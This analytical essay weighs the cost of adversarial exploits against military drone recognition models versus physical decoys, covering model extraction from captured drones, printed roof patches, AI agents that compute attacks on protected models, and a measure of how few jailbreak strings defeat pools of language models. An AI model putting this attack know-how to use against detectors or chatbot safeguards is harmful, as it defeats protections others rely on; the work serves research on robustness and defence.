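The contrast between an exploit found once and decoys built one by one leaves out the decoy's designer. Somebody had to work out the shape of the rubber tank, choose a material that would hold air, and test whether it looked right from above. Every tank made afterwards reused that work. Decoys therefore have a discovery cost too, and the full comparison has to include it. With D for the cost of designing the decoy and d for the cost of building each one, the exploit is cheaper when

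N > (F − D) / (d − m)

The truck example assumed that designing the decoy cost nothing (D = 0). If the design cost $1 million, the exploit would become cheaper from the 422nd truck instead of the 527th. This correction matters only when the deceiver needs a new decoy, because the price of one already on sale includes the manufacturer's design costs.

A monoculture can also make decoys more effective. A deceiver who has captured one drone can show its model a dummy and keep changing the dummy's paint or outline until the model classifies it as a tank. Every dummy built to that design should then have a good chance of fooling other drones that use the same model. He could not do the same with a captured photo interpreter, because the interpreter's colleagues might look for different signs. Identical drones let him spread the cost of perfecting a decoy over many copies, although he still has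 to pay to build each one.

A model update that defeats the pattern would expose all thousand trucks at once, so Scharre's warning about identical systems failing at the same moment applies to the deceiver too. An accurate dummy is harder to defeat with an update, because a model that learns to ignore anything shaped like a tank will also ignore real tanks.

A cautious deceiver might therefore choose $10,000 decoys over an exploit that averages $5,500 per truck, or pay for a second pattern to keep in reserve. Finding the second pattern would cost another $5 million and raise his average to $10,500 per truck, even if he never printed it.

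## What does it cost to find an exploit?

The deceiver in the truck example paid $5 million to find his pattern, but that figure was a guess. A better estimate has to start from the work involved:

F = learning about the model + obtaining or imitating it + computing the pattern + testing it on real sensors

Some searches also fail. If only one in four produces a pattern that works outdoors, the deceiver should expect to pay for four searches to get one that works. At $1.25 million per search, the total is the $5 million in the example.

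### Learning about the model and getting a copy

The deceiver first needs to know what kind of model he faces, and some of this is easy to guess because researchers tend to settle on similar designs for a given task. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 RAND report by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, pointed out that an opponent who knows that a drone uses image recognition can be fairly sure that it runs a convolutional neural network, the standard type of image model. In 2025, Raff, Benaroch and Farris added in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that engineers often start from networks already trained on ImageNet, a public collection of photographs.

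The weights are much harder to guess, but a captured drone may contain them if its model runs on board. The deceiver's engineers can remove the computer from the wreck, copy its storage and look for the file with the weights. They also have to work out how the drone's software crops and resizes each picture before the model receives it. Once they can run the model on their own machines, they can use white-box attacks instead of black-box ones.

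The manufacturer can prevent this by encrypting the file or programming the drone to erase it. The crash can also destroy the memory, and the recovered model may be older than the one now in use. Encryption is not a complete defence, because the drone has to decrypt the model to use it. If the computer still works, the deceiver may be able to feed it pictures and record its outputs, the kind of access that a black-box attack on a commercial service relies on.

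He could also use those outputs to train a copy of the model, which is called model extraction. Raff and colleagues describe two commercial cases. In one, researchers submitted sentences to a machine-translation service and trained their own model on the translations until it matched the original. In the other, somebody noticed that the email security company Proofpoint left information from its spam filter in the emails it had checked. This information was enough to build a copy of the filter and use it to find ways past the real one.

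The closest parallel to a captured drone is Cylance, an antivirus program sold to the public. People who took the program apart found a list it used to avoid raising false alarms about harmless software. They copied text from that list into malicious files, and Cylance then classified the files as harmless. An army that flies drones over enemy territory also puts its software within the enemy's reach, although the enemy may have to repair the hardware first.

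A deceiver may want to steal the model used to search for his trucks so that he can learn its particular mistakes. Raff and colleagues doubt that model theft usually makes sense, because a thief could build his own model with similar effort and a stolen copy will never be better than the original. This is a good argument about a company that wants a competing product, but it doesn't apply to the deceiver, who has no use for a better detector.

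### How much does secrecy help?

To measure how much each piece of knowledge helps an attacker, Zhang and colleagues trained a small network on CIFAR-10, a public collection of about 60,000 images. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels and shows one of ten kinds of object, such as a car, a dog or a ship. The network classified 73 per cent of unaltered images correctly.

They attacked it with the fast gradient sign method, which takes only one step along the gradient. An attacker without the network's weights had to use a substitute. The table shows the results for five levels of attacker knowledge. "Architecture" means the number and arrangement of the network's layers.

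| What the attacker had | Fall in accuracy | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, training images and architecture | 65 points | 8% |
| Training images and architecture | 63 points | 10% |
| Architecture only | 58 points | 15% |
| Training images only | 57 points | 16% |
| None of these | 55 points | 18% |

Complete secrecy raised the network's accuracy under attack by only ten percentage points. Random guessing among ten kinds of object would be 10 per cent accurate, so the network was nearly useless in every case. An attacker who already had the training images and the architecture gained only two points by also stealing the weights.

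Keeping the training images secret also raises the discovery cost, F, because the attacker has to collect and label his own. But he pays for this only once, so in the truck example another $2 million would add just $2,000 per truck. He may not need to spend that much, because the pictures he needs are of his own vehicles, which he can photograph whenever he likes.

Zhang and colleagues still recommend that the Pentagon protect its model weights and training data. But in a note, they say that knowing these details gives an attacker a minor advantage, and advise weighing that advantage against the cost of keeping them secret.

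A drone's detector might give quite different results. CIFAR-10 images are small and very alike, and the researchers suspect that this made the attacker's substitute unusually similar to the real network. They tried to reduce the similarity by blurring the attacker's training images, as if he had used a different camera, but his attack became only two points weaker. The attacker could also change every pixel in the file, whereas a deceiver with a printed sheet can change only a small part of the scene. The network has 64 hidden layers in the main text but three in a note, so it is hard to say how wrong the attacker's guess about the architecture was.

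Other evidence suggests that secrecy matters more. Raff and colleagues cite a study in which attackers with imperfect knowledge, in more realistic conditions, succeeded at most 33 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent for attackers with full knowledge.

In the truck example, whether it is worth searching for a pattern can depend on which result is closer to the truth. Suppose the pattern's 50 per cent success rate requires a captured model. If working without one reduced success in the same proportion as in the CIFAR-10 test, the rate would be about 42 per cent, and the deceiver would recover his $5 million at the 120th truck instead of the 102nd. If it reduced success by two thirds, he would need 310 trucks, so an army with 200 would have a reason to search for a pattern only if it had captured a drone.

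The side fielding a model can also replace it after losing a copy. Zhang and colleagues tested a defence that divides the training images into parts, trains a separate model on each, and keeps all but one in reserve. If the model in use is stolen, the defender switches to a reserve, and the attacker has full knowledge only of a model no longer in use. But each model was weaker because it learned from fewer images. With three models, accuracy under a black-box attack was between 10 and 12 per cent, compared with 18 per cent for a single model trained on all the images, a loss almost as large as the theft would have caused.

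### Can AI systems compute the attack?

A deceiver who has a copy of the model still has to find an exploit. This has been a job for specialists, especially when the model's designers have tried to protect it. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could do it instead. These agents are language models that can write and run programs, look at the results and try again.

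The test contains 75 protected image models. Fifty-one come from the original code of published research, and the other 24 are simplified versions written as exercises for students. The agent receives the code and 1,000 images, and it may alter the images only slightly. It succeeds if the model's accuracy falls below half its normal level.

The agent works in four stages. It gets the model running, rewrites it to give it a usable gradient, tries a single step along that gradient, and repeats the step to build a full attack. On the 51 research models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed the first stage for 31, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the fourth for 11. Of its 40 failures, 29 came before it had a gradient, so most of the difficulty was in understanding someone else's code. No agent defeated any of the 16 models written in an old version of TensorFlow, a common programming library. Software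 from a captured drone could be similarly difficult, since it would come without instructions and might depend on unusual hardware.

The scores soon improved. When Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) published the conference version of *AutoAdvExBench* in July 2025, the newer Claude Opus 4 defeated 30 per cent of the research models and 79 per cent of the exercises. The best combination of agents defeated 37 and 87 per cent. AI systems have become better at programming since then, so these scores probably understate what current systems can do.

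Some of the agents' success could come from memory, because researchers had already published attacks on several of these models and the agents may have seen them in training. However, Carlini and colleagues found that even giving an agent the published attack did not noticeably improve its results.

In the first round of tests, each attempt on a protected model cost between $0.51 and $3.74. The cheapest agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, defeated 13 per cent of the research models, so each success cost roughly $4. At this price, an agent that usually fails can still be useful, because a deceiver can run it hundreds of times and check each result automatically.

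Agents may also improve the methods of attack. In *Claudini* (2026), researchers gave agents a library of existing attacks and a program for scoring new ones, and the agents devised algorithms that beat more than 30 existing methods. Those attacks were against language models and required full access to the target, so the result doesn't show that agents could improve attacks that use a pattern on a truck roof.

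All of this lowers only the cost of computing the exploit. The agents changed pixels in image files and did not have to capture a drone or print anything. Suppose $1 million of the $5 million in the truck example pays specialists to compute the exploit, and agents reduce this to almost nothing. The average cost falls from $5,500 to about $4,500 per truck, and the deceiver breaks even at the 81st truck instead of the 102nd. The saving would matter most to a small force that could not otherwise afford the search.

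### Testing still has to happen outdoors

To test printed patches, Zhang and colleagues drove a Jeep around a remote property with high desert and dense foliage while a professional drone photographer filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet. The researchers had full knowledge of the three detection models they were trying to fool. In computer tests, their patches had reduced detection to nearly zero. Outdoors, the patches disrupted detection at low altitude but stopped working above about 100 feet, where the camera could no longer resolve the pattern.

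A deceiver who skipped testing could fit a thousand trucks with a pattern that does nothing. Testing requires vehicles, printed sheets, a suitable camera and flights at different heights and in different light, and he may have to compute a new pattern after each failure. A captured drone helps here too, because its camera is the one he has to fool. He also has to hide the trials from the other side. An AI agent can suggest the next pattern, but he still has to wait for the weather to change, so testing will probably account for a growing share of F as computing gets cheaper.

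An attacker cannot save much by relying on published results. Zhang and colleagues reproduced many attacks from the research literature but could not reproduce some others, and they suspect that the original papers included only their best examples.

### Why compute a pattern if a cruder trick works?

Some researchers doubt that many opponents would go to this much trouble. Raff and colleagues model when it is worthwhile for a defender to use robust training, which trains an AI model to resist adversarial exploits. Robust training can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training, and the resulting model is usually less accurate on ordinary images.

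Let A be the accuracy of the ordinary model, z the accuracy lost by making it robust, and q the share of images that contain an attack. An ordinary mistake costs cₙ and a mistake caused by an attack costs cₐ. The model assumes that every attack fools the ordinary model and none fools the robust one, although the robust one still makes its usual mistakes on attacked images. Leaving aside the cost of training, the two models are equally good when

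q × cₐ × (A − z) = (1 − q) × cₙ × z

The left side is the loss that the robust model prevents on attacked images, and the right side is the loss from its extra mistakes on all other images. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the equation reduces to z = q × A. For a model with 95 per cent accuracy and attacks in 1 per cent of images, robustness is worthwhile only if it lowers accuracy by less than 0.95 percentage points.

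Raff and colleagues acknowledge that the result changes greatly when attacks are more harmful than ordinary mistakes. By the same equation, the robust model could lose 8.7 points and still be the better choice if a mistake caused by an attack is ten times as harmful, or 48 points if it is a hundred times as harmful. An army might well consider missing a hidden missile launcher a hundred times as harmful as an ordinary mistake.

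Their case against robust models therefore depends on q being very small, and they argue that it usually is because attackers have easier options. Somebody who wants to falsify a cancer diagnosis can change the patient's record instead of computing a pattern for the scan. Criminals can hide malicious software from antivirus programs with ready-made "packing" tools that disguise a file's contents. Allodi, Massacci and Williams likewise found that computer criminals prefer flaws that are simple to exploit.

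Raff and colleagues chose the values of q for different kinds of attack by judgement, not by counting attacks. They put q close to zero for white-box attacks, partly because anyone who knows everything about a company's model has probably broken into its network and could do more damage in other ways. But a deceiver who has captured a drone may know everything about its model without having access to the rest of the enemy's systems, so an exploit could be the best use he has for it. Raff and colleagues make exceptions for governments that face hostile states and for products that an opponent can take apart. They also expect exploits to become more attractive as defenders close off the easier methods.

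Some experimental evidence supports the claim that cruder methods work better. Zhang and colleagues tested a program that identifies people by their voices on recordings of 100 Mandarin speakers. They compared three simple changes to the recordings with a computed attack, which adds carefully chosen noise that a listener can't hear.

| Change to the recording | Speakers identified correctly |
|---|---|
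| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Computed noise | 70% |
| Added static | 56% |
| Lower sampling rate | 32% |

The sampling rate is the number of times per second that a recording stores the level of the sound. Reducing it by only 10 per cent made the program much less accurate, although people could not hear the difference. Anyone with ordinary audio software can do this without any knowledge of the program.

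The comparison was not quite fair because the researchers had designed the computed attack's noise to fool a different kind of program, one that turns speech into text. On that task it could succeed every time, and noise computed for the voice-identification program might have done much better. However, the computed attack failed when the researchers played the altered recordings into a microphone and sent them by radio, because background noise drowned out the changes. The test shows that an attacker should try simple tricks first, but not that they are always better. Results for voice recordings may also be a poor guide to attacks on pictures of trucks.

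### Crude tricks can be reused too

Adversaries who have simpler methods may not bother with computed patterns, but that doesn't make deception expensive. A lower sampling rate that confuses one copy of a program should confuse every identical copy, and a radio operator can apply it to all his messages by changing one setting. This is still an adversarial exploit, and finding it costs almost nothing. F is the cost of finding the cheapest exploit that works, so an easy alternative to a computed pattern lowers F.

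Suppose the deceiver in the truck example tries several kinds of netting and finds one that hides a truck from the model 30 per cent of the time. The trials cost $50,000 and the netting costs $1,000 per truck. He recovers his money with the second truck, and with 1,000 trucks he makes almost $29 million. The computed pattern, which works 50 per cent of the time, would make him $44.5 million with 1,000 trucks, but it is the better choice only if he has at least 242. Raff and colleagues' objection is therefore most convincing for small forces. If the netting worked as well as the pattern at a similar cost per use, computing a pattern would not be worthwhile for a force of any size.

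The fielding side can often see crude tricks and correct for them. Zhang and colleagues suggest converting all recordings to the same low sampling rate before the program analyses them. They also found that statistical analysis easily separated the quiet, slow and noisy recordings from normal ones, but that recordings with computed noise were much harder to pick out.

Their simulation of radar images gave a similar result. Foot-wide metal corner reflectors are cheap, easy to carry, and show up as bright spots on radar. Placing one at the centre of each vehicle reduced a detector's score for finding and identifying vehicles from 57 to 32 per cent. Retraining the detector on images with reflectors raised its score to 56 per cent. Reflectors also draw attention to their location, which makes them poorly suited to concealment.

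Yet a quick correction does less harm to a deceiver who has spent little on discovery. In the truck example, the deceiver lost $2.5 million on the computed pattern if it stopped working after 50 trucks. The netting would still make $1.4 million over the same 50 trucks, and the deceiver could spend some of that looking for the next trick. Because such netting costs only $1,000 per truck, the fielding side could make it unprofitable only by cutting its success rate to about one in a hundred, or by correcting the model almost as soon as the first truck used it.

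## How many systems does one exploit reach?

The truck example assumed that a single pattern works half the time on any of a thousand trucks, against any drone the fielding side flies. That is a strong assumption, because a pattern can fail if the scene or camera is different or if the drone runs another model.

### One pattern for many scenes

Early attacks computed a new change for every picture, so a deceiver would have had to start again for each truck. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) showed that adding the same faint layer of colour to every photograph can fool a model on most of them. The layer could change no pixel by more than 10 on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, a difference people hardly notice.

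Their program starts with a blank layer and works through 10,000 photographs. Whenever the layer fails to change the model's label for a photograph, the program calculates the smallest extra change that would, adds it to the layer, and trims the layer back to the size limit. It repeats the whole round until the layer fools the model on a chosen share of the photographs. In a test on 50,000 new photographs, the layers changed the label of 78 to 94 per cent, depending on the network.

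The method also works with far less data. A layer computed from 500 photographs fooled one network on more than 30 per cent of new photographs, even though the network sorted pictures into 1,000 kinds of object and the 500 included at most one example of most kinds. Shuffling the photographs produced quite different layers, so a network has many such weaknesses.

A deceiver can't add a layer to the whole picture, and he doesn't know where the drone will be when it takes one. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, dealt with the unknown viewpoint by building it into the calculation. Their optimiser looks for the surface pattern x that maximises

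average of log P(wrong label | t(x)) − λ × average visible change

Here t is a random combination of angle, distance, lighting and camera noise, P is the probability the model assigns to the wrong label, and λ sets the penalty for changes that people would notice. At each step the program draws a batch of random views and averages their gradients. A change that helps from one angle and hurts from another largely cancels out, which leaves changes that work from most angles. Du and colleagues applied the same principle by varying the size, angle and brightness of their roof patches.

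Athalye and colleagues tested this on 200 virtual objects. On average, the model gave an object the chosen wrong label in 83 per cent of random views, though the rate was much lower for some objects. They also photographed two 3D-printed objects 100 times each. The model labelled a turtle as a rifle in 82 photographs, as something else incorrect in 16, and as a turtle in two. It labelled a baseball as an espresso in 59 and as a baseball in ten.

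Deceiving a system from a wider range of angles generally requires a larger change to the object. A deceiver can't enlarge a truck's roof, so he may have to choose between a pattern that works well from directly above and one that works moderately well from many directions. In simulations by Shrestha and colleagues, the printable patch lost more than two thirds of its success when the test included views that weren't from overhead.

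Whether it helps to prepare a pattern for bad weather depends on how success is measured. Woo and Lee computed some patches with simulated rain, snow, fog and changes of light, and others without. In computer tests, roof patches computed without weather cut the detector's objectness scores by 73 per cent, compared with 54 per cent for those computed with it. The patches computed without weather did better even on test pictures with added weather, cutting scores by 64 per cent compared with 54 per cent. Woo and Lee conclude that simulated weather is unnecessary.

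The result is reversed on their other measure, average precision, which shows how well a detector finds cars without raising false alarms. Average precision was 56 per cent with no patch, 6.0 per cent with roof patches computed without weather, and 4.1 per cent with roof patches computed with weather. The patches computed with weather also lowered it more in both other placements and on the pictures with added weather. A deceiver wants drones to miss his trucks, so average precision is probably more relevant to him.

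Outdoors, a moving car is a useful test because its angle to the camera keeps changing. Roof patches lowered the scores of two moving cars to 34 and 29 per cent of normal. When the same cars were parked, their scores fell to between 20 and 29 per cent. These figures probably come from the same field trial that Du and colleagues reported, because Woo and Lee attach a citation to their table of outdoor results and its highest and lowest values match those in the earlier paper. The figures are averages over video recorded at 25 frames per second. If a patch fails in one frame in 25, a drone that reports every detection will report the car within about a second.

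Vehicles are easier to disguise with an adversarial pattern than people are, because a surface like a truck's roof keeps its shape. *UV-Attack* (2025), a study of attacks on person detectors, points out that clothes fold and bodies change pose, which makes it hard to simulate how a pattern will look when worn.

### The same model behind different cameras

Two drones running identical models give the same output only if the models receive the same input. Before a picture reaches the model, a processor in the camera turns the sensor's raw readings into colours, removes noise and sharpens edges. The drone's software may then compress and resize the picture. A difference at any of these stages can weaken an attack pattern that depends on exact colours or fine detail.

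*Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* (2021) describes an extreme case, in which attacks were tuned to the image processor or lens of one car camera. They produced the chosen wrong label more than 90 per cent of the time with that camera but left other cameras unaffected, even though all of them fed the same classifier. The result shows that systems with identical weights don't always make the same mistakes. It doesn't show that an ordinary pattern will usually fail on a second camera, because the researchers designed these attacks to be selective.

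A deceiver can design a patch to work across different cameras. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patches for Designing Camera-Agnostic Attacks against Person Detection*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2024) attribute unstable, hard-to-reproduce physical attacks to neglect of the camera. In their method, one program improves the patch while another adjusts a simulated camera processor to make it fail. They report that the resulting patch hid people from detectors on two cameras and four smartphones. This preparation raises the discovery cost, F, but not the cost of printing another copy.

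The same attack can also affect identical drones differently depending on their height. Zhang and colleagues' Jeep patches failed above about 100 feet, so a drone at 80 feet might miss a vehicle that an identical drone at 200 feet reports.

Software settings also affect how many systems one exploit reaches. The two patched cars that scored below Du and colleagues' detection threshold both scored above 0.3. With a threshold of 0.3, the same weights would have detected both cars but produced more false alarms elsewhere. Updates create a larger difference between systems, because a deceiver faces two models if only half the drones in a fleet have received new weights.

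When several drones search for the same truck, differences in their cameras, heights and settings help the side using them, because a deceptive pattern on the truck has to work under several somewhat different conditions.

### One pattern against different models

A pattern reaches the most systems if it also works on models with different weights. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed a pattern for each of six well-known image networks and tested it on the other five. The table shows the share of new photographs whose label changed when the pattern was added.

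| Network used to compute the layer | Fooled on the same network | Range on the other five |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 94% | 42–72% |
| CaffeNet | 93% | 40–74% |
| GoogLeNet | 79% | 39–46% |
| VGG-16 | 78% | 56–73% |
| VGG-19 | 78% | 54–74% |
| ResNet-152 | 84% | 46–51% |

The highest rates occur between networks with similar designs. VGG-16 and VGG-19 are nearly the same, and a layer computed on either fooled the other almost as often as it fooled its own network. Layers from GoogLeNet, which has a very different design, did worst, but even they fooled other networks, which the attacker had never used, on about 40 per cent of photographs or more.

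The steepest drop in the table is from 93 to 40 per cent. If the truck pattern's success rate fell by the same proportion on a second drone model, it would go from 50 to about 21 per cent. The deceiver would recover his $5 million at the 240th truck instead of the 102nd, and with 1,000 trucks he would still make about $16 million. But $10,000 decoys that work half the time would make him $40 million. The pattern would make more than the decoys only if it kept at least 91 per cent of its success rate on the new model, and in this table only the two VGG siblings meet that threshold.

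Transfer between drone models may well be weaker than in the table. All six networks were trained on the same public photographs, and the attack changed every pixel. The YOLO patches that Du and colleagues mention did poorly even against the next version of the same detector.

### How many attacks does it take to defeat a group of models?

A transfer rate describes one pattern and one pair of models. A military with many models needs to know how many patterns its opponent would have to find to defeat most of them. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, published in October 2026, propose a measure for this, systemic adversarial robustness (SAR):

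SAR = fewest distinct attacks that together defeat a chosen share of the models ÷ number of models

If the chosen share is 85 per cent of 20 models, the attacker has to defeat 17. If three attacks are enough, SAR is 3/20, or 0.15. If a single attack is enough, SAR is 0.05, the lowest possible value for 20 models, and the group is in effect a monoculture, however different the models look. If no set of attacks is enough, the paper sets SAR to 1.

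Finding the fewest attacks is a version of a classic puzzle called set cover. Every possible attack defeats some set of models, and the attacker wants to cover 17 models with as few sets as possible. Checking every combination would take too long, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use a greedy method. Their program computes one attack against all the models together, crosses off those it defeats, and repeats the process on the rest until it has crossed off 17. If a joint attack defeats none of the remaining models, the program attacks one of them alone.

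The greedy method may use more attacks than necessary, so its estimate can be too high but never too low. The paper proves a limit on this error:

greedy count ≤ (1 + ln τ / α) × true minimum

The number of models to defeat is τ, and α, between 0 and 1, describes how close each computed attack comes to the best possible one. For 17 models and perfect attacks, the greedy count is at most 3.8 times the true minimum. If each attack defeats only half as many models as the best one would, the limit rises to 6.7 times. Nobody can observe α in practice, so the formula shows where errors come from but can't guarantee the accuracy of a particular estimate. Any error is bad for the side fielding the models, because they may be easier to defeat than the estimate suggests.

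The first experiments used small networks that read handwritten digits from a public collection called MNIST. Each of three pools contained 20 networks:

- In the low-diversity pool, the networks had the same design, training images and training method, and differed only in their random starting weights.
- In the medium-diversity pool, the design stayed the same, but the networks learned from different samples of the images, with different random distortions and training settings.
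- In the high-diversity pool, the designs varied as well. Sixteen networks were convolutional, with several layouts, and four were of the simpler type used in the other pools.

When the attacker could change each pixel by at most 5 per cent of the brightness range, the high-diversity pool had a much higher SAR than the other two, and it kept its advantage as the limit rose. Diversity may not explain all of that advantage. The high-diversity pool was also the most accurate, at 99.2 per cent against 98.0 and 98.3, and its convolutional networks may have been harder to fool individually. Because SAR is 1 whenever the attacks fail, a pool of identical networks could also score well if they were hard to fool.

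In a second experiment, the researchers gave the same 20 diverse networks further training. They first trained a larger "teacher" network and had it label 240,000 images of digits, then trained all 20 networks on those labels, a procedure known as distillation. The number of attacks needed to defeat 85 per cent of the pool fell substantially. There was no noticeable change in how often an attack on a single network succeeded, so testing each network separately would not have revealed the problem.

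The same team then tested large language models, the kind behind chatbots. An attack here is a string of text that follows a harmful request and makes the model answer instead of refusing. One pool had six models, five of them from the Qwen family, and a more varied pool had eight models from five developers. The researchers compared the original models with versions trained on outputs from DeepSeek-R1 and with versions trained further on outputs from Claude Opus 4.6. The table gives the average SAR over 100 harmful requests.

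| Pool and share to defeat | Original | After DeepSeek-R1 | After Claude Opus 4.6 as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models, all | 0.543 | 0.512 | 0.288 |
| Six models, half | 0.203 | 0.202 | 0.168 |
| Eight models, all | 0.676 | 0.509 | 0.478 |
| Eight models, half | 0.255 | 0.186 | 0.175 |

Defeating all eight models took 5.4 attacks on average before the extra training and 3.8 after it. For the pool of six, the average fell from 3.3 to 1.7. The second teacher caused nearly all of the drop in the pool of six, but the first caused most of the drop in the pool of eight, so neither teacher consistently caused the larger drop. Even before the extra training, one or two attacks were enough to defeat half the models in either pool.

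In a third pool of ten smaller models, training on DeepSeek-R1 outputs lowered SAR by 15.0 per cent. Unlike the digit networks, these models also became less robust individually, by 5.3 per cent. The method counts a model as already defeated if it answers a harmful request without any attack. If the extra training made some models less likely to refuse, that alone would reduce the number of attacks needed.

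These results may not hold for drones, because Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested no military systems or aerial detectors. They also assumed a white-box attacker who can compute attacks against every model in the pool. A deceiver would have to capture one drone of each kind to do that.

The deceiver would also be limited to one pattern at a time on a truck's roof, whereas someone attacking a chatbot can try one string after another. SAR doesn't account for this limit, because it counts a model as defeated if any attack in the set works on it. If drones with different models search the same road, three patterns that each defeat a third of the models can't be combined to hide a truck from all of them. The three patterns would work only if each model had its own sector and the deceiver knew which model was searching which sector.

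In that case the discovery cost is proportional to SAR. Suppose 15 models guard equal sectors with 1,000 trucks between them, and each pattern costs $5 million to find. At an SAR of 0.676, the figure for the original eight language models, the deceiver would need about ten patterns. These would cost $50 million, slightly more than the $49.5 million the trucks bring in after printing costs. At 0.478, the deceiver would need about seven patterns, which would cost $35 million and leave a profit of $14.5 million. Ratios from chatbots are no guide to real detectors, but the example shows how shared training could make an attack worthwhile without any single model getting worse.

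### How many drones share a recognition model?

All of this assumes weapons that find targets with a recognition model, and there were few of them in mid-2025. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), neither Russia nor Ukraine had used AI drones at scale by early June 2025. Both had drones with "machine vision", but in most of them a pilot chose the target. The drone then stored the target's image and steered towards it, even if jamming cut the radio link.

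A pattern that stops a model from reporting trucks is useless against such a drone, because the pilot has already found the truck. The deceiver would need a different exploit, one that makes the drone lose its lock. Such drones sometimes lose their lock even when nobody is trying to deceive them. In footage from January 2024, a Russian Lancet-3 locked onto an armoured vehicle, then turned away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris.

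The Institute for the Study of War also described exceptions, including a Russian drone that reportedly detects, classifies and selects targets without an operator's approval. Russian forces were launching 30 to 50 of them a day, in test groups of two to six. A week later, Stepanenko, Trach and colleagues (2025), in *Russian Force Generation and Technological Adaptations Update June 11, 2025*, relayed a Ukrainian military intelligence report on the V2U, a Russian attack drone that can search for and select targets by itself. It carries a Chinese minicomputer with an Nvidia Jetson Orin module. Drones with the same computer may still have different weights, because a manufacturer can load a different model into each batch. Engineers could check by comparing the model files from two wrecks, if they could read them.

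More recent reports describe wider use but still little independence. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* summarises research by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank that interviewed dozens of Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers. CSIS found no system on the Ukrainian battlefield that finds, selects and attacks targets entirely by itself, which is hard to reconcile with the claims about the V2U. It also found that recognition software now works at about one kilometre on average, up from 300 metres.

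Ukraine bought 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5% of the roughly two million drones produced that year. Some of the 10,000 probably only lock onto a target that a pilot has chosen, and several companies sell competing modules, so fewer than 10,000 must have shared any one recognition model.

Such a small share would make the exploit lose money in the truck example. The pattern gains the deceiver $50,000 per truck on average if every drone that threatens the truck uses the vulnerable model. If only one in 200 does, the average gain is $250, less than the $500 it costs to print and fit the pattern. To break even with 1,000 trucks, the deceiver needs the model to guide about 11 per cent of the drones that threaten them. A decoy doesn't have this problem, because it may also fool human pilots.

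But averages across the whole front can mislead. If most of the drones over one supply road ran the same recognition model, as might happen where Ukraine uses the Hornet-2, a pattern that fools it could be worth using there and nowhere else. The 2024 figure is also dated, because the technology has since become easy to buy. UA.News' *Ukrainian Kolibri FPV drones have been equipped with an artificial intelligence module* describes AURA AI, a module that marks vehicles on the pilot's screen and classifies them. Two Ukrainian brigades have used it in combat, and other units can order drones with it through Brave1's online market. The pilot still has to confirm each attack, but he may never look closely at a truck that the module fails to mark.

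The number of drone types is a poor guide to how varied their recognition models are. According to The Decoder, a Ukrainian recognition module called ZIR fits several kinds of drone, so five different aircraft might all run the same weights. ZIR's developers trained its software on publicly available data, which a deceiver could also collect and use to build a substitute model. None of these reports gives the number of drones that run any one model, so the size of the largest group sharing a model remains unknown.

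Shared training could give even competing products the same flaws. Hale (2026), in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*, reports that Enabled Intelligence plans to train AI drones on 500,000 hours of video from the war. That is far too much for people to label frame by frame, so developers would probably let an existing model do much of the labelling. Every detector trained on the footage would then learn from the same model's labels. If drone detectors behave like the digit networks, they could share many flaws and still pass every test run on one product at a time.

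## What does each further use cost in the field?

The claim that a deceiver can repeat an exploit at almost no added cost depends on a guess that printing and fitting one more pattern costs $500. If discovering the exploit costs $5 million and he uses it on 1,000 trucks, discovery comes to $5,000 per truck. He could then spend up to another $5,000 on each truck before $10,000 decoys that worked equally well became cheaper. That second $5,000 has to cover everything his crews do to each additional truck.

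### Copying a file or covering a roof

Copying a digital exploit costs nothing, but the deceiver has to insert it somewhere between the camera and the model. Zhang and colleagues point out that this would require breaking into the other side's network, where he could do more damage than altering pictures would. They therefore assume he must change the scene in front of the camera instead.

After a successful break-in, the cost per use, m, depends on where the model runs. If every drone sends its video to one server, the deceiver could alter all of the video with a single break-in, at no further cost. If each drone runs the model on board, the deceiver may have to break into the drones one at a time.

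Radio is an exception because the deceiver produces the signal himself and can alter a voice message before he sends it. Zhang and colleagues needed about a minute of computing to create hidden noise for each second of recorded speech. A 30-second message would therefore take half an hour, which is very little work per use. Their noise did not survive transmission, but they cite a newer method, FAKEBOB, that succeeded in 70 to 100 per cent of tests over the air. Experimenters usually run such tests in a quiet room with the loudspeaker beside the microphone.

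Hiding a truck from a camera takes a physical exploit, and its cost per use has more parts:

m = printing or paint + fitting + upkeep + extra attention + risk of exposure

Printing a patch is cheap. Woo and Lee printed their roof patch at 1,189 by 841 millimetres, the size of a standard A0 poster. Their alternative was three strips, each 3.2 metres long and 20 centimetres wide, laid on the ground around the car. A crew would have to lay these out at every stop and collect them before driving off, and *ARMOR* notes that they are realistic only for stationary cars.

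Suppose a weatherproof roof sheet costs $100 and fitting it costs $50 in labour (both prices are invented). If mud and sunlight force the crew to replace it every two weeks, 13 fittings over six months cost $1,950 per truck. This is almost four times the original guess, but decoys would become cheaper only after 33 fittings per truck.

Using the attack on different types of vehicle adds some work. Shrestha and colleagues require a decal to fit on one flat panel, because a sheet stretched over a cab, the gap behind it and the cargo bed would have no continuous surface to lie on. They also cite research on aircraft in which a patch small enough for a small plane was too small to work on a large one. An army with several types of truck may therefore need to make the pattern in several sizes and test each one.

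### RAND's Jeep trial

The low price of a printed sheet matters only if the sheet works. In RAND's 2022 Jeep trial, digital patches cut detection to nearly zero, but printed ones stopped working above about 100 feet. Zhang and colleagues attached patches to the Jeep and laid others on the ground along its route.

The team had trained one detector on satellite images, another on overhead pictures of cars, and a third on drone footage of a Humvee in a desert. None had a category for Jeeps. Without patches, all three still located the vehicle in most frames, although the satellite-trained model often labelled it a building.

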